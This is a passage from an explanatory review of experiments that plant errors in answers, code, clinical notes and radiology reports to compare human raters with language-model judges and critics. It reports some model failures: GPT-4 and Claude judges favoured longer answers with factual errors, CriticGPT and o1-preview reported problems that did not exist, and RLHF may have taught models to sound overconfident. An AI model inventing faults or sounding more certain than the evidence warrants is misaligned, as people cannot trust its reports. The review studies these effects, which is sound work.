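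The experts' figures are much less certain because they rest on 200 comparisons spread over 66 pairings, or about three per pairing. Wu and Aji defend the number by citing the US Chess Federation, which considers 25 games enough to assess a player, and each kind of answer appeared in at least 28 of the experts' comparisons. But with so few comparisons, chance alone could easily move the gap between two ratings by 100 points. The experts' 25-point penalty for one minor error is therefore indistinguishable from zero, though their 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to be due to chance.

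The small sample probably also makes the experts look more lenient than they were. Chess-style ratings take many games to spread out from their starting value. With the step size K at 32, a competitor moves only about three-quarters of the way to its eventual rating in 33 games, the average number each competitor played in the experts' comparisons. If Wu and Aji ran the usual calculation on those 200 games, more games might have widened the gap from 270 points to about 350, which is roughly Claude-1's figure. The difference between the experts and Claude-1 is therefore too small to mean much, but the difference between the experts and the crowd is large enough to matter, because the crowd's ratings stayed close together even after many games.

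### Errors against length and grammar

Wu and Aji emphasize a different result, that answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This holds for only some groups of raters.

GPT-4 penalized major errors more heavily than the other raters did, but it penalized bad grammar even more. It rated long answers with bad grammar at 771 and answers with several major errors at 861. At those ratings, it would choose the answer with major errors over the correct but ungrammatical one 63% of the time, and Claude-1 would do so 61% of the time. Experts would choose the ungrammatical answer 78% of the time, and crowd workers were almost evenly split.

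Length had a similar effect. The next table shows how often each group would choose a long flawed answer over a short correct one.

| Long answer, against a short correct one | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 65% | 65% | 77% | 86% |
| Several minor errors | 59% | 49% | 68% | 65% |
| Several major errors | 58% | 31% | 40% | 21% |

Both models usually preferred an answer with several minor errors to one without them that was 50 words shorter. Only the crowd workers usually preferred the longer answer when it had several major errors, though Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found cases where GPT-4 did too, even after it had pointed out the errors.

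The models were partly following instructions, since the prompt includes level of detail as a criterion and, as Wu and Aji note, a longer answer usually has more detail.

In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question asking for strategies for resolving conflicts at work. The longer answer recommended communication and empathy but also contained two planted errors. One was an "Ollivander Method" involving a trust-building ritual and a magical solution, and the other was a "Watson 5-step resolution technique". The shorter answer was correct but had some mistakes in its English. GPT-4 connected the name Ollivander with Harry Potter and suggested that its appearance might be "a misunderstanding or a typographical error". It accepted the five-step technique as genuine, listing it among the practical methods. It wrote that the Ollivander error "mildly affects the accuracy" but still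 chose the longer answer.

Wu and Aji also counted how often the longer answer won across all pairings. It won 67.9% of the time with GPT-4, 66.8% with Claude-1, 57.1% with the crowd and 51.9% with the experts. They conclude that the experts were the least biased towards length, but the ratings don't really support this. The long answers average 154 points more than the short ones in the experts' ratings, compared with 93 points in the crowd's. The count also includes many pairs of nearly equal length, where a few words decide which answer is longer, and the experts' share rests on only 200 comparisons. It is safer to conclude that both models favored long answers more than people did, and that it is unclear which human group favored them more.

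### Ties, answer order and agreement

The crowd's ratings run from 921 to 1091 and the experts' from 832 to 1162, while GPT-4's run from 582 to 1482. Wu and Aji describe both groups of people as indecisive, and point out that they declared more ties than the models:

| | Ties | First answer wins | Second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 9.3% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 35.5% | 44.5% |
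| Claude-1 | 2.8% | 52.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4 | 5.2% | 50.4% | 44.4% |

"Indecisive" describes the experts better than the crowd workers. Crowd workers picked a winner in nine out of ten comparisons, so their ratings are close together mainly because their choices offset each other. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether those workers were guessing or had different priorities.

Both models chose the first answer more often than the second, GPT-4 by six percentage points and Claude-1 by eight. This should largely cancel out in their ratings, because they judged each pair in both orders. The experts seem to have leaned towards the second answer. Their percentages work out to 89 choices for the second answer and 71 for the first, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if they had no preference.

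Wu and Aji then measured how often two groups gave the same verdict on the same comparison, using Cohen's kappa (κ), where 0 again means chance. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51. Every pairing that involved people was between 0.08 and 0.14:

| | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Experts | | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude-1 | | | 0.51 |

The experts agreed with GPT-4 (0.09) only slightly more than with the crowd (0.08), even though the experts and GPT-4 both rated major errors far below correct answers. One reason is that a rating averages over many comparisons, so two groups can rank the kinds of answer similarly while often disagreeing about individual pairs. The experts' ties also lower the figure, because a tie counts as a disagreement whenever GPT-4 picked a winner. Still, replacing these experts with GPT-4 would have changed a large share of the individual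 verdicts.

These figures look inconsistent with the roughly 80% agreement between model judges and people that Zheng and colleagues reported. Wu and Aji explain that the 80% excludes ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With those included, Zheng and colleagues' own figure is about 60%. The lower figure is more relevant here because a small factual error might change the verdict when two answers are close.

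### Asking about accuracy separately

A single verdict mixes accuracy with everything else that a rater cares about. Wu and Aji therefore repeated the experiment with three questions in place of one. Accuracy covered factual correctness and logical consistency. Helpfulness covered relevance and depth, and language covered clarity, coherence, grammar and tone. They calculated a separate Elo rating for each, and report results for the crowd, the experts and GPT-4. These are some of the ratings for accuracy:

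| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
| Correct, short | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |
| One minor error, long | 1026 | 1090 | 1120 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1036 | 1044 | 993 |
| Several major errors, long | 1030 | 963 | 794 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1076 | 1018 |

Asking about accuracy separately largely fixed GPT-4's ordering. Short correct answers now ranked second, behind long correct ones and ahead of every answer with a factual error. Cutting a correct answer to 50 words lowered its rating by 42 points, compared with 386 in the single overall rating. Answers with bad grammar also moved above those with several minor or major errors. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had preferred long flawed answers largely because of how it weighed accuracy against other qualities, not because it failed to notice the errors.

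Asking specifically about accuracy helped crowd workers much less. They gave long correct answers an accuracy rating of 1056 and long answers with several major errors 1030, so the correct answers would be expected to win 54% of the time. For short answers, the ratings were 963 and 955, an expected win rate of 51%. Crowd workers also rated every kind of long answer as more accurate than every kind of short one. At these ratings, they would pick a long answer with several major errors as more accurate than a short correct one about 60% of the time.

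People rated all three qualities on one form, while the GPT-4 figures above come from three separate queries. Wu and Aji also tried a single query that asked GPT-4 for all three ratings, as the form did. GPT-4 then became worse at isolating accuracy and ranked long answers with one minor error or with spelling mistakes above short correct ones. But it would still choose a long correct answer over a badly wrong one 94% of the time, so the difference in format can't explain the crowd's 54%.

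The language ratings are a useful check because spotting bad grammar takes no research. GPT-4 rated ungrammatical answers at 560 for language and correct ones at 1415. The crowd rated them at 991 and 1036, which gives the correct answers an expected win rate of only 56%. For the experts, the rate was 66%. Wu and Aji suggest that people are less sensitive to language errors. Poor fact-checking is also unlikely to fully explain the crowd's flat ratings, since the crowd hardly penalized bad grammar either.

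GPT-4 had some trouble distinguishing the qualities even in separate queries. For language, it rated answers with several major factual errors 420 points below correct ones, although their English was probably no worse. Some of this gap may be legitimate, since the definition of language includes coherence, and an answer that recommends Floga isn't very coherent.

Wu and Aji take the closeness of the experts' accuracy ratings to their earlier overall ratings as a sign that experts put accuracy first. The evidence for this is thin, because the experts' overall ratings differ from their accuracy ratings by 37 points on average and from their helpfulness ratings by 43, so they follow helpfulness almost as closely as accuracy.

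Wu and Aji present the crowd's results under the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", but their conclusion only advises caution. The milder advice fits the evidence better because they tested workers from one platform, with one vote per comparison and a short minimum reading time. Crowd raters with more training or a stronger reason to read carefully might have done better. Wu and Aji also acknowledge that accuracy, helpfulness and language don't cover everything that matters in an answer, and that other people might define the three differently.

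### Newer judges

There appears to be no replication of this experiment with model judges from 2025 or 2026. Later papers cite it, but sometimes for only half of what it found. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites it as evidence that language models prefer eloquent but less accurate answers. GPT-4 and Claude did prefer such answers when the accurate answer was short or ungrammatical. But when length and fluency were similar, both models favored correct answers over badly wrong ones more strongly than the crowd workers did.

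*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on whether extra length still makes model judges forgive errors. It tested seven judges on 2,092 pairs of answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a flawed one containing an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or an omission. In one variant, the flawed answer was padded to about twice its length. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the test was too easy to distinguish between them.

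Li and colleagues therefore also looked at 245 pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong. To pass the length test, a judge had to choose the correct answer both with and without the padding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 85% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% and GPT-4o only 20%. These figures exaggerate the judges' weaknesses, because the selection favors pairs they found hard. Still, the spread suggests that the trade-off GPT-4 made in 2023 is not a fixed property of model judges.

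Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro make another 139 pairs harder, so that the pairs weren't selected by the judges' own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the correct answer in 76% of these pairs and GPT-4o in 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct in only 37% of the pairs involving omissions, usually preferring the answer that had left something out, but there were just 30 of these pairs. The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

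The closest recent test with both human and model raters used faulty reasoning instead of false facts. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people on Prolific a set of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. The participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5, as did GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some participants read that a person had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. A control group read nothing about the author.

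People rated sound comments 3.84 on average, whatever the label. The control group rated fallacious ones 2.40, about 1.4 points lower. That gap was larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.2 points and about twice the 0.7 points of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, people's gap fell to about 0.5 points, smaller than that of all three models. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

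Nahar and colleagues' result shows that people hired online can penalize flawed text at least as heavily as recent models do. It doesn't overturn Wu and Aji's result, because the tasks are very different. Nahar and colleagues introduced their participants to logical fallacies beforehand and asked them about logic directly. Fallacies are also visible in the text, so participants had nothing to look up, and they typically spent 26 minutes on the whole study. The direct question can't fully explain the difference in results, since Wu and Aji's crowd workers were also asked directly about accuracy and still barely distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones.

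## Planted errors given to paid specialists and to models

Wu and Aji's crowd workers could vote after 20 seconds, and their experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, so the results don't show what people can do when they know the subject and have time to check. Planted-error tests of programmers, doctors and radiologists come closer to those conditions, but they mainly measure whether people find an error, not how much they mark an answer down for it.

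### How OpenAI tested programmers and models

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critique-writing model based on GPT-4, on planted bugs. They also used planted bugs to compare CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with paid programmers.

Contractors planted errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data in which at least half the lines were Python code. In one example, a user had asked for a function that makes a list of n lists, and ChatGPT's code correctly created n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced this with `[[]] * n`. The result looks identical when printed, but all n entries are the same list, so anything the program adds to one of them appears in all of them.

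OpenAI wanted bugs that were hard for a model to find, so contractors could run a model critic on the altered code and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found the bug all three times, the contractor had to try a trickier one. The critic was ChatGPT for part of the project and an early CriticGPT for another part. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the models and the research team.

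The rule still lets through many bugs that a model usually catches. Suppose a critic finds a bug 80% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it finds the bug three times in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the bug has about a 49% chance of passing.

A different contractor then reviewed the altered code and wrote a critique. These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could decline a task but declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. They could also run the code and consult reference manuals, while ChatGPT and CriticGPT wrote critiques from the question and answer alone.

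Finally, contractors from the same pool rated the critiques. They compared critiques of the same code in sets of four, without knowing who or what had written them, and no one rated their own. They used the description that came with each planted bug to score whether each critique had pointed it out, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"). They also answered questions about other serious problems, trivial complaints, invented problems and overall quality. Raters agreed most on whether a critique included the planted bug, which makes this the most reliable measure.

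### Models caught more bugs and invented more problems

ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart but don't print the percentages. For overall quality, they report that raters preferred the model's critique to the contractor's more than 80% of the time, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

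CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because OpenAI had trained it mostly on code with bugs that the same pool of contractors had planted. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such specialised training and still caught more bugs than people did.

McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques to find out why. They give three explanations, which they think account for most of the shortfall, in order of importance:

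1. The contractors made fewer comments than the models did.
2. They sometimes lacked specific knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply very hard to spot.

The number of comments matters so much because a longer list is more likely to include any given bug. OpenAI controlled the length of CriticGPT's lists. For each piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 samples and selected a critique based on its reward model score plus a bonus for each comment. With a larger bonus, the critiques covered more real problems but also made more false claims. The standard setting produced four comments on average. Contractors might also have caught more bugs if OpenAI had told them to list at least four problems, though they would probably have raised more false alarms too.

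The contractors' critiques contained far fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than the models' did, and CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. In one published sample, a function was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly objected that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. It also warned that opening files in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the user had asked only for a function that returns a file. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the issues other than the path check.

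It is difficult to say how much better the models were at telling good code from bad, because the comparison on planted bugs has no matching set of sound programs from which to get the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. The models may have been more sensitive to bugs, more likely to flag any code as faulty, or both. The contractors didn't know particular libraries, which suggests that at least part of the gap was in sensitivity.

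McAleese and colleagues also gave some contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques contractors wrote alone, and had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's unedited ones. So people with Python experience could recognise some of the model's false alarms even when they wouldn't have found the real bugs themselves.

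The contractors were typical of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT, so they are the right group for studying what RLHF rewards. They weren't the best programmers available, and McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely have outperformed the models.

### Bugs that ChatGPT made by itself

McAleese and colleagues repeated the comparison with naturally occurring bugs. They used programming answers for which a human rater had already given a low score and a clear explanation of what was wrong. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on these bugs. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' 62.8% of the time, equivalent to about 91 Elo points.

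| | Planted bugs | ChatGPT's own bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bug came from | A contractor edited ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT wrote it |
| How OpenAI selected it | A model critic had usually missed it at least once in three attempts | A person had already found it |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters preferred CriticGPT to a contractor | Over 80% | 63% |

The difference between 80% and 63% can't all be attributed to planting, because the planted bugs had passed a test designed to make them hard for models, while the naturally occurring ones were all bugs that at least one person had found. The second set therefore leaves out any bug that the original rater overlooked, and those are the bugs on which people are likely to do worst. McAleese and colleagues confirm that contractors wrote thorough critiques more often for the naturally occurring bugs.

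The 63% also measures preference, which depends on how concise a critique is and whether it makes false complaints, as well as on whether it finds the bug. It is easy to confuse with the 63% in OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which is how often raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT, also on naturally occurring bugs.

Without the search procedure, training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of bug that were rare among them. Its lead over ChatGPT was therefore larger on planted bugs than on bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

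In a harder test, CriticGPT hardly helped. OpenAI generated many solutions to difficult problems like those in programming contests, then paired one that passed the automatic tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early model the size of GPT-4 made no significant difference to their accuracy, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was lopsided, since ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve each problem and the critic got only one to review it. Still, the models' lead over contractors on planted bugs doesn't show that they can find every bug people miss.

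### Rechecking answers that a person had called flawless

OpenAI also had many training answers, mostly not about code, that contained no planted errors and that a human rater had marked "flawless". McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large sample of them. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

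These percentages don't show that the critiques made people four times as likely to find an error, because they are shares of different sets of answers. The 24% is a share of the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers that had not first been sorted by a model. If CriticGPT flagged 250 out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, contractors would confirm a serious problem in 60 of them, or 6% of the 1,000, which is the same rate that unaided contractors found. If it flagged 500, the confirmed problems would come to 12%. The comparison therefore depends on the share of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't give.

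The reviewers also had different information. A written complaint can point a reader to a real error, or persuade them that a sound answer is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing problems the model invented. Neither percentage can be the share of errors caught without a list of the true errors.

The recheck does show that a "flawless" rating from a paid human rater did not guarantee a flawless answer. With CriticGPT's critiques, contractors judged hundreds of answers much more harshly, and even without the critiques, a second person strongly disagreed with the rating on one answer in 17.

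### Later code reviewers at OpenAI

CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it as "designed for simpler tasks" and unsuitable for practical use. They trained a newer reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding models. The newer reviewer can search all of a project's code and run programs, whereas CriticGPT read one short answer.

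Giving GPT-5 these abilities made it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that its sensitivity improved and that it wasn't just flagging more issues.

OpenAI then made the deployed reviewer more cautious, accepting that it would miss some bugs. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

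Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, any comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If a false alarm instead wastes 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 54%. A reviewer that comments only above such a threshold would miss more planted bugs than one that reports everything it suspects, even if both understood the code equally well.

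Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known problems the newer reviewer found, but they didn't have people review the same code for comparison. The test covered only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't determine whether any new ones the reviewer raised were real. The reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex.

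### Two doctors and MEDEC's clinical notes

Doctors did better than models in at least one comparison, though the result depends on how false alarms are scored. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. The errors were wrong diagnoses, treatments, drugs, disease-causing organisms or next steps in a patient's care.

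Most of the texts began as medical exam questions. One question is about the next step in treating a newborn with a broken collarbone. The right answer is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt, and the wrong options include surgery and physical therapy. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote the right answer into one version of the case and a wrong answer into another.

The other 488 texts were real notes from three hospital systems connected with the University of Washington. In half of these, medical students replaced a term with a similar but incorrect one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader had evidence of the mistake.

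The test set had 925 texts, and 51% of them contained an error. Two doctors reviewed 569 of the texts, while the models reviewed all 925. Doctors and models had to decide whether a text contained an error, identify the sentence with the error and correct it. The next table compares the doctors with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed for complex reasoning.

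| | Right about whether there was an error | Also right about the sentence | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | 66% | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | 67% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 66% | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 67% | 61% | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |

The two accuracy columns come directly from Ben Abacha and colleagues. The other three are derived from those figures and their separate results for each type of error. The doctors' values in those three columns are approximate, because calculating them requires assuming that the notes the doctors reviewed had the same mix of errors as the full test set.

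Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that the doctors outperformed the models. Doctor 1 was clearly the most accurate at judging whether a note contained an error, and Doctor 2 was slightly ahead of Claude. But when they also had to identify the sentence with the error, Claude was level with both doctors.

The model o1-preview flagged 95% of the flawed notes and pointed to the right sentence in 83% of them, compared with about 66% for each doctor. It did clearly best on misses but lost on accuracy because it also flagged 62% of the sound notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues also noted that in many cases it reported errors that did not exist. Its d′ falls between those of the two doctors, and with this many notes, chance could explain the gap between o1-preview and either of them. The more obvious difference is that o1-preview flagged notes far too readily.

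The prompt may have contributed to this. It described the text as either correct or containing one error, without indicating how common errors were. Its statement that finding and correcting the error "requires medical knowledge and reasoning" could also suggest that there was one to find.

Ben Abacha and colleagues think o1-preview may have benefited from familiar material. It correctly judged 73% of the exam-based notes, which came from public texts, but only 58% of the private hospital notes, where guessing would give about 50%. This explanation doesn't hold for all models, because Claude did better on the hospital notes (75%) than on the exam-based ones (68%). The doctors also differed, with Doctor 1 more accurate on the exam-based notes and Doctor 2 on the hospital notes.

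### When a planted medical error isn't clearly wrong

Some of MEDEC's exam-based errors are debatable. An exam asks for the best next step, but a step that isn't the best can still be reasonable. One note describes a 50-year-old woman with anaemia, heartburn and stomach pain. The correct version refers her for an endoscopy, a camera examination of the digestive tract. The flawed version says she completed a test for hidden blood in her stool. That test is a wrong answer to the exam question, but a note saying she had it isn't obviously mistaken.

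None of the reviewers shown for this note found the planted error. Doctor 1 objected that the patient hadn't had proper follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy. Doctor 2 and Claude marked the note as correct. Most of the OpenAI models changed a sentence about her vitamin supplements. If the note has other weaknesses, as Doctor 1 believed, a reviewer can raise a reasonable objection and still be marked wrong on both finding the erroneous sentence and correcting it.

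In a much clearer example, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the flawed note diagnoses aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The examination found no heart murmur, which is one reason to doubt that diagnosis. Both doctors and several OpenAI models changed it to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude detected the mismatch between the diagnosis and the findings, but it changed the findings instead, adding a murmur. A yes-or-no score for error detection would count this as a success, even though Claude changed the wrong part of the note.

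*MEDIC* (2024), which uses MEDEC to test medical models, identifies MEDEC's limit of one error per note as a weakness. Real notes can contain several errors, and a reviewer who knows that a test note has at most one can stop reading after finding it.

*MedErrBench* (2026) extends the task to other languages, testing models on detecting, locating and correcting medical errors. *MedGuards* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic. The models tested include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are mostly newer than the models the two doctors were compared with, but none is among the strongest models of 2026.

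### Radiologists checking reports

Radiology reports suit this kind of experiment because in many hospitals a senior colleague already corrects a trainee's first version. According to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Radiological Society of North America, 2024), Gertz and colleagues collected 200 reports from one institution and planted 150 errors in half of them. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and a mixed category. GPT-4 and six doctors then looked for the errors.

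*ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the error detection rates. The doctors' rates are averages for each pair.

| | Errors caught out of 150 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 134 | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 82.7% |
| Two attending radiologists | 120 | 80.0% |
| Two radiology residents | 120 | 80.0% |

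Senior radiologists caught only ten more errors than GPT-4, and the study included only two senior radiologists. The attending radiologists, who are fully qualified, did no better on average than the residents, who are still training. This may be because much of the task tested proofreading rather than medical knowledge, since anyone who reads carefully can spot a misspelled word or a left knee that becomes a right knee.

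The readers also worked quickly. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review of the field, reports that the fastest doctor took 25.1 seconds per report, at a cost of $0.42, while GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds, at a cost of $0.03. The doctors had the relevant skills, but at least one spent far less time on a report than OpenAI's contractors spent on a piece of code. The catch rates also leave out false alarms, which matter more to a hospital than to an experimenter because someone has to check each one.

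Other radiology experiments also include proofreading errors. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* compares GPT-4, GPT-4o and two openly available models. Its prompt lists the kinds of error to look for, starting with typing mistakes and words that speech-recognition software might have transcribed wrongly, then wrong numbers and units, and later misinterpreted findings. A high score on such a mixture could come mostly from the easier errors.

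Newer models don't always do well on the harder errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, report a much worse result than GPT-4's 83%, though both models are newer than GPT-4. They tested the models "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompt. A likely reason for the contrast is that the sets of errors were different. Catching a misspelling requires much less medical understanding than noticing that a report's conclusion could lead to the wrong treatment.

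## What people miss when no model is compared with them

An experiment with only human raters can help explain why people miss errors, though it can't show whether a model would have done better. Raters may not try to check the facts, may not know enough to recognise a false statement, or may notice it and decide not to lower the score. The comparisons with models only hint at which of these reasons applies. OpenAI's contractors missed some bugs because they didn't know a particular library, while Wu and Aji's crowd workers barely marked down advice that most adults could see was absurd.

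### What lowers an overall score

In the first of two studies, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to requests to summarise a news article, describe a product, or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowd raters checked the answers for ten faults, including factual errors, changes to information in the request, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

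In Hosking and colleagues' regression, refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and changes to information in the request had much smaller effects. Four faults, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare to show that raters tolerate them.

Part of the contrast may come from how reliably people flag each fault. Raters agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and regression tends to underestimate the effect of a fault that people flag unreliably. Also, nobody had asked the people giving overall scores to check facts, so many of them may have missed the errors rather than forgiven them.

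### Overall impressions

Hosking and colleagues also included mismatched answers, which a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. But they also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the request. The instructions told them to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

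Some of these complaints are understandable. If someone asks for a description of a lamp and gets one of a kettle, a rater might reasonably call the description false. But that doesn't explain the extra reports of self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge each fault.

A good first impression could hide errors in the same way. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to consider dense answers with many references better, whether or not the references were credible, and they overlooked factual errors among so much information.

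The order of the questions may also affect the scores. Hosking and colleagues asked the people who flagged faults for an overall score, and these scores matched the flagged faults more closely than the other group's scores did. Looking for specific faults first probably makes people give them more weight, but the match could also be closer because the same person made both judgments.

### Assertive answers

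The second study tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers, using hidden instructions to change the style. The instructions told the model to sound uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline had no instruction about style. Different groups of crowd raters flagged errors, gave overall scores, and confirmed that the tone had changed as intended.

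This design changes the tone of answers but plants no errors, so the models may have made more mistakes in one tone than in another. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The next table compares their rates for factual errors with the crowd's, excluding refusals. The last column divides the crowd's rate by theirs, which gives the share of errors the crowd caught if all its flags were correct, and an upper limit on that share if some were wrong.

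| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to Hosking and colleagues | Most the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd ranked the three tones by number of errors in the opposite order to Hosking and colleagues. It reported the most errors in the uncertain answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the fewest. They note that the uncertain answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

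Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves, or about 60 for each of five styles, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is about six. With so few, the true error rate may not have differed between the tones at all. The crowd's shortfall on assertive answers is too large to be due to chance, and there is reasonable evidence that it was larger than the shortfall on uncertain ones. However, these comparisons depend on taking Hosking and colleagues' judgment as the truth, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

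The method may also make individual raters look worse than they were. In the first study, four raters judged each answer and Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict. The second study had a similar setup. The crowd's figure would therefore not include an error that only one rater in four noticed.

This could matter a lot, because different people find different errors. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), a test of an automatic scoring program, annotators looked for factual errors in 300 news summaries. On average, only slightly more than one annotator marked each error found. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators settled on 65 errors. A majority vote would probably have discarded most of those errors.

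Raters also gave more assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Training on such scores could teach a model to sound more certain than it should. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

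### Fabrications in short answers

Researchers who plant the errors don't have to estimate how many there are. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people on Prolific to rate answers to general questions. GPT-3.5 had written a correct version of each answer, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the correct answer was white, the minor fabrication was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, described as a secret guarded by space agencies.

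Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and never more than one version of the same answer. For each one, they could click "like", "dislike" or "share" before rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. A rating counted as correct if it was 4 or 5 for a sound answer, or 1 or 2 for a fabricated one.

| Version | Average accuracy rating | Correct verdicts | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.99 | 72% | 71% | 10% |
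| Minor fabrication | 3.21 | 29% | 52% | 28% |
| Major fabrication | 2.43 | 53% | 34% | 48% |

These people distinguished between the versions far better than Wu and Aji's crowd workers did, but they still liked about half of the answers with minor fabrications. A rating of 3 meant "unsure" and counted as a wrong verdict, so the 29% doesn't mean that the other 71% believed the fabrication. The average rating for these answers was close to 3.

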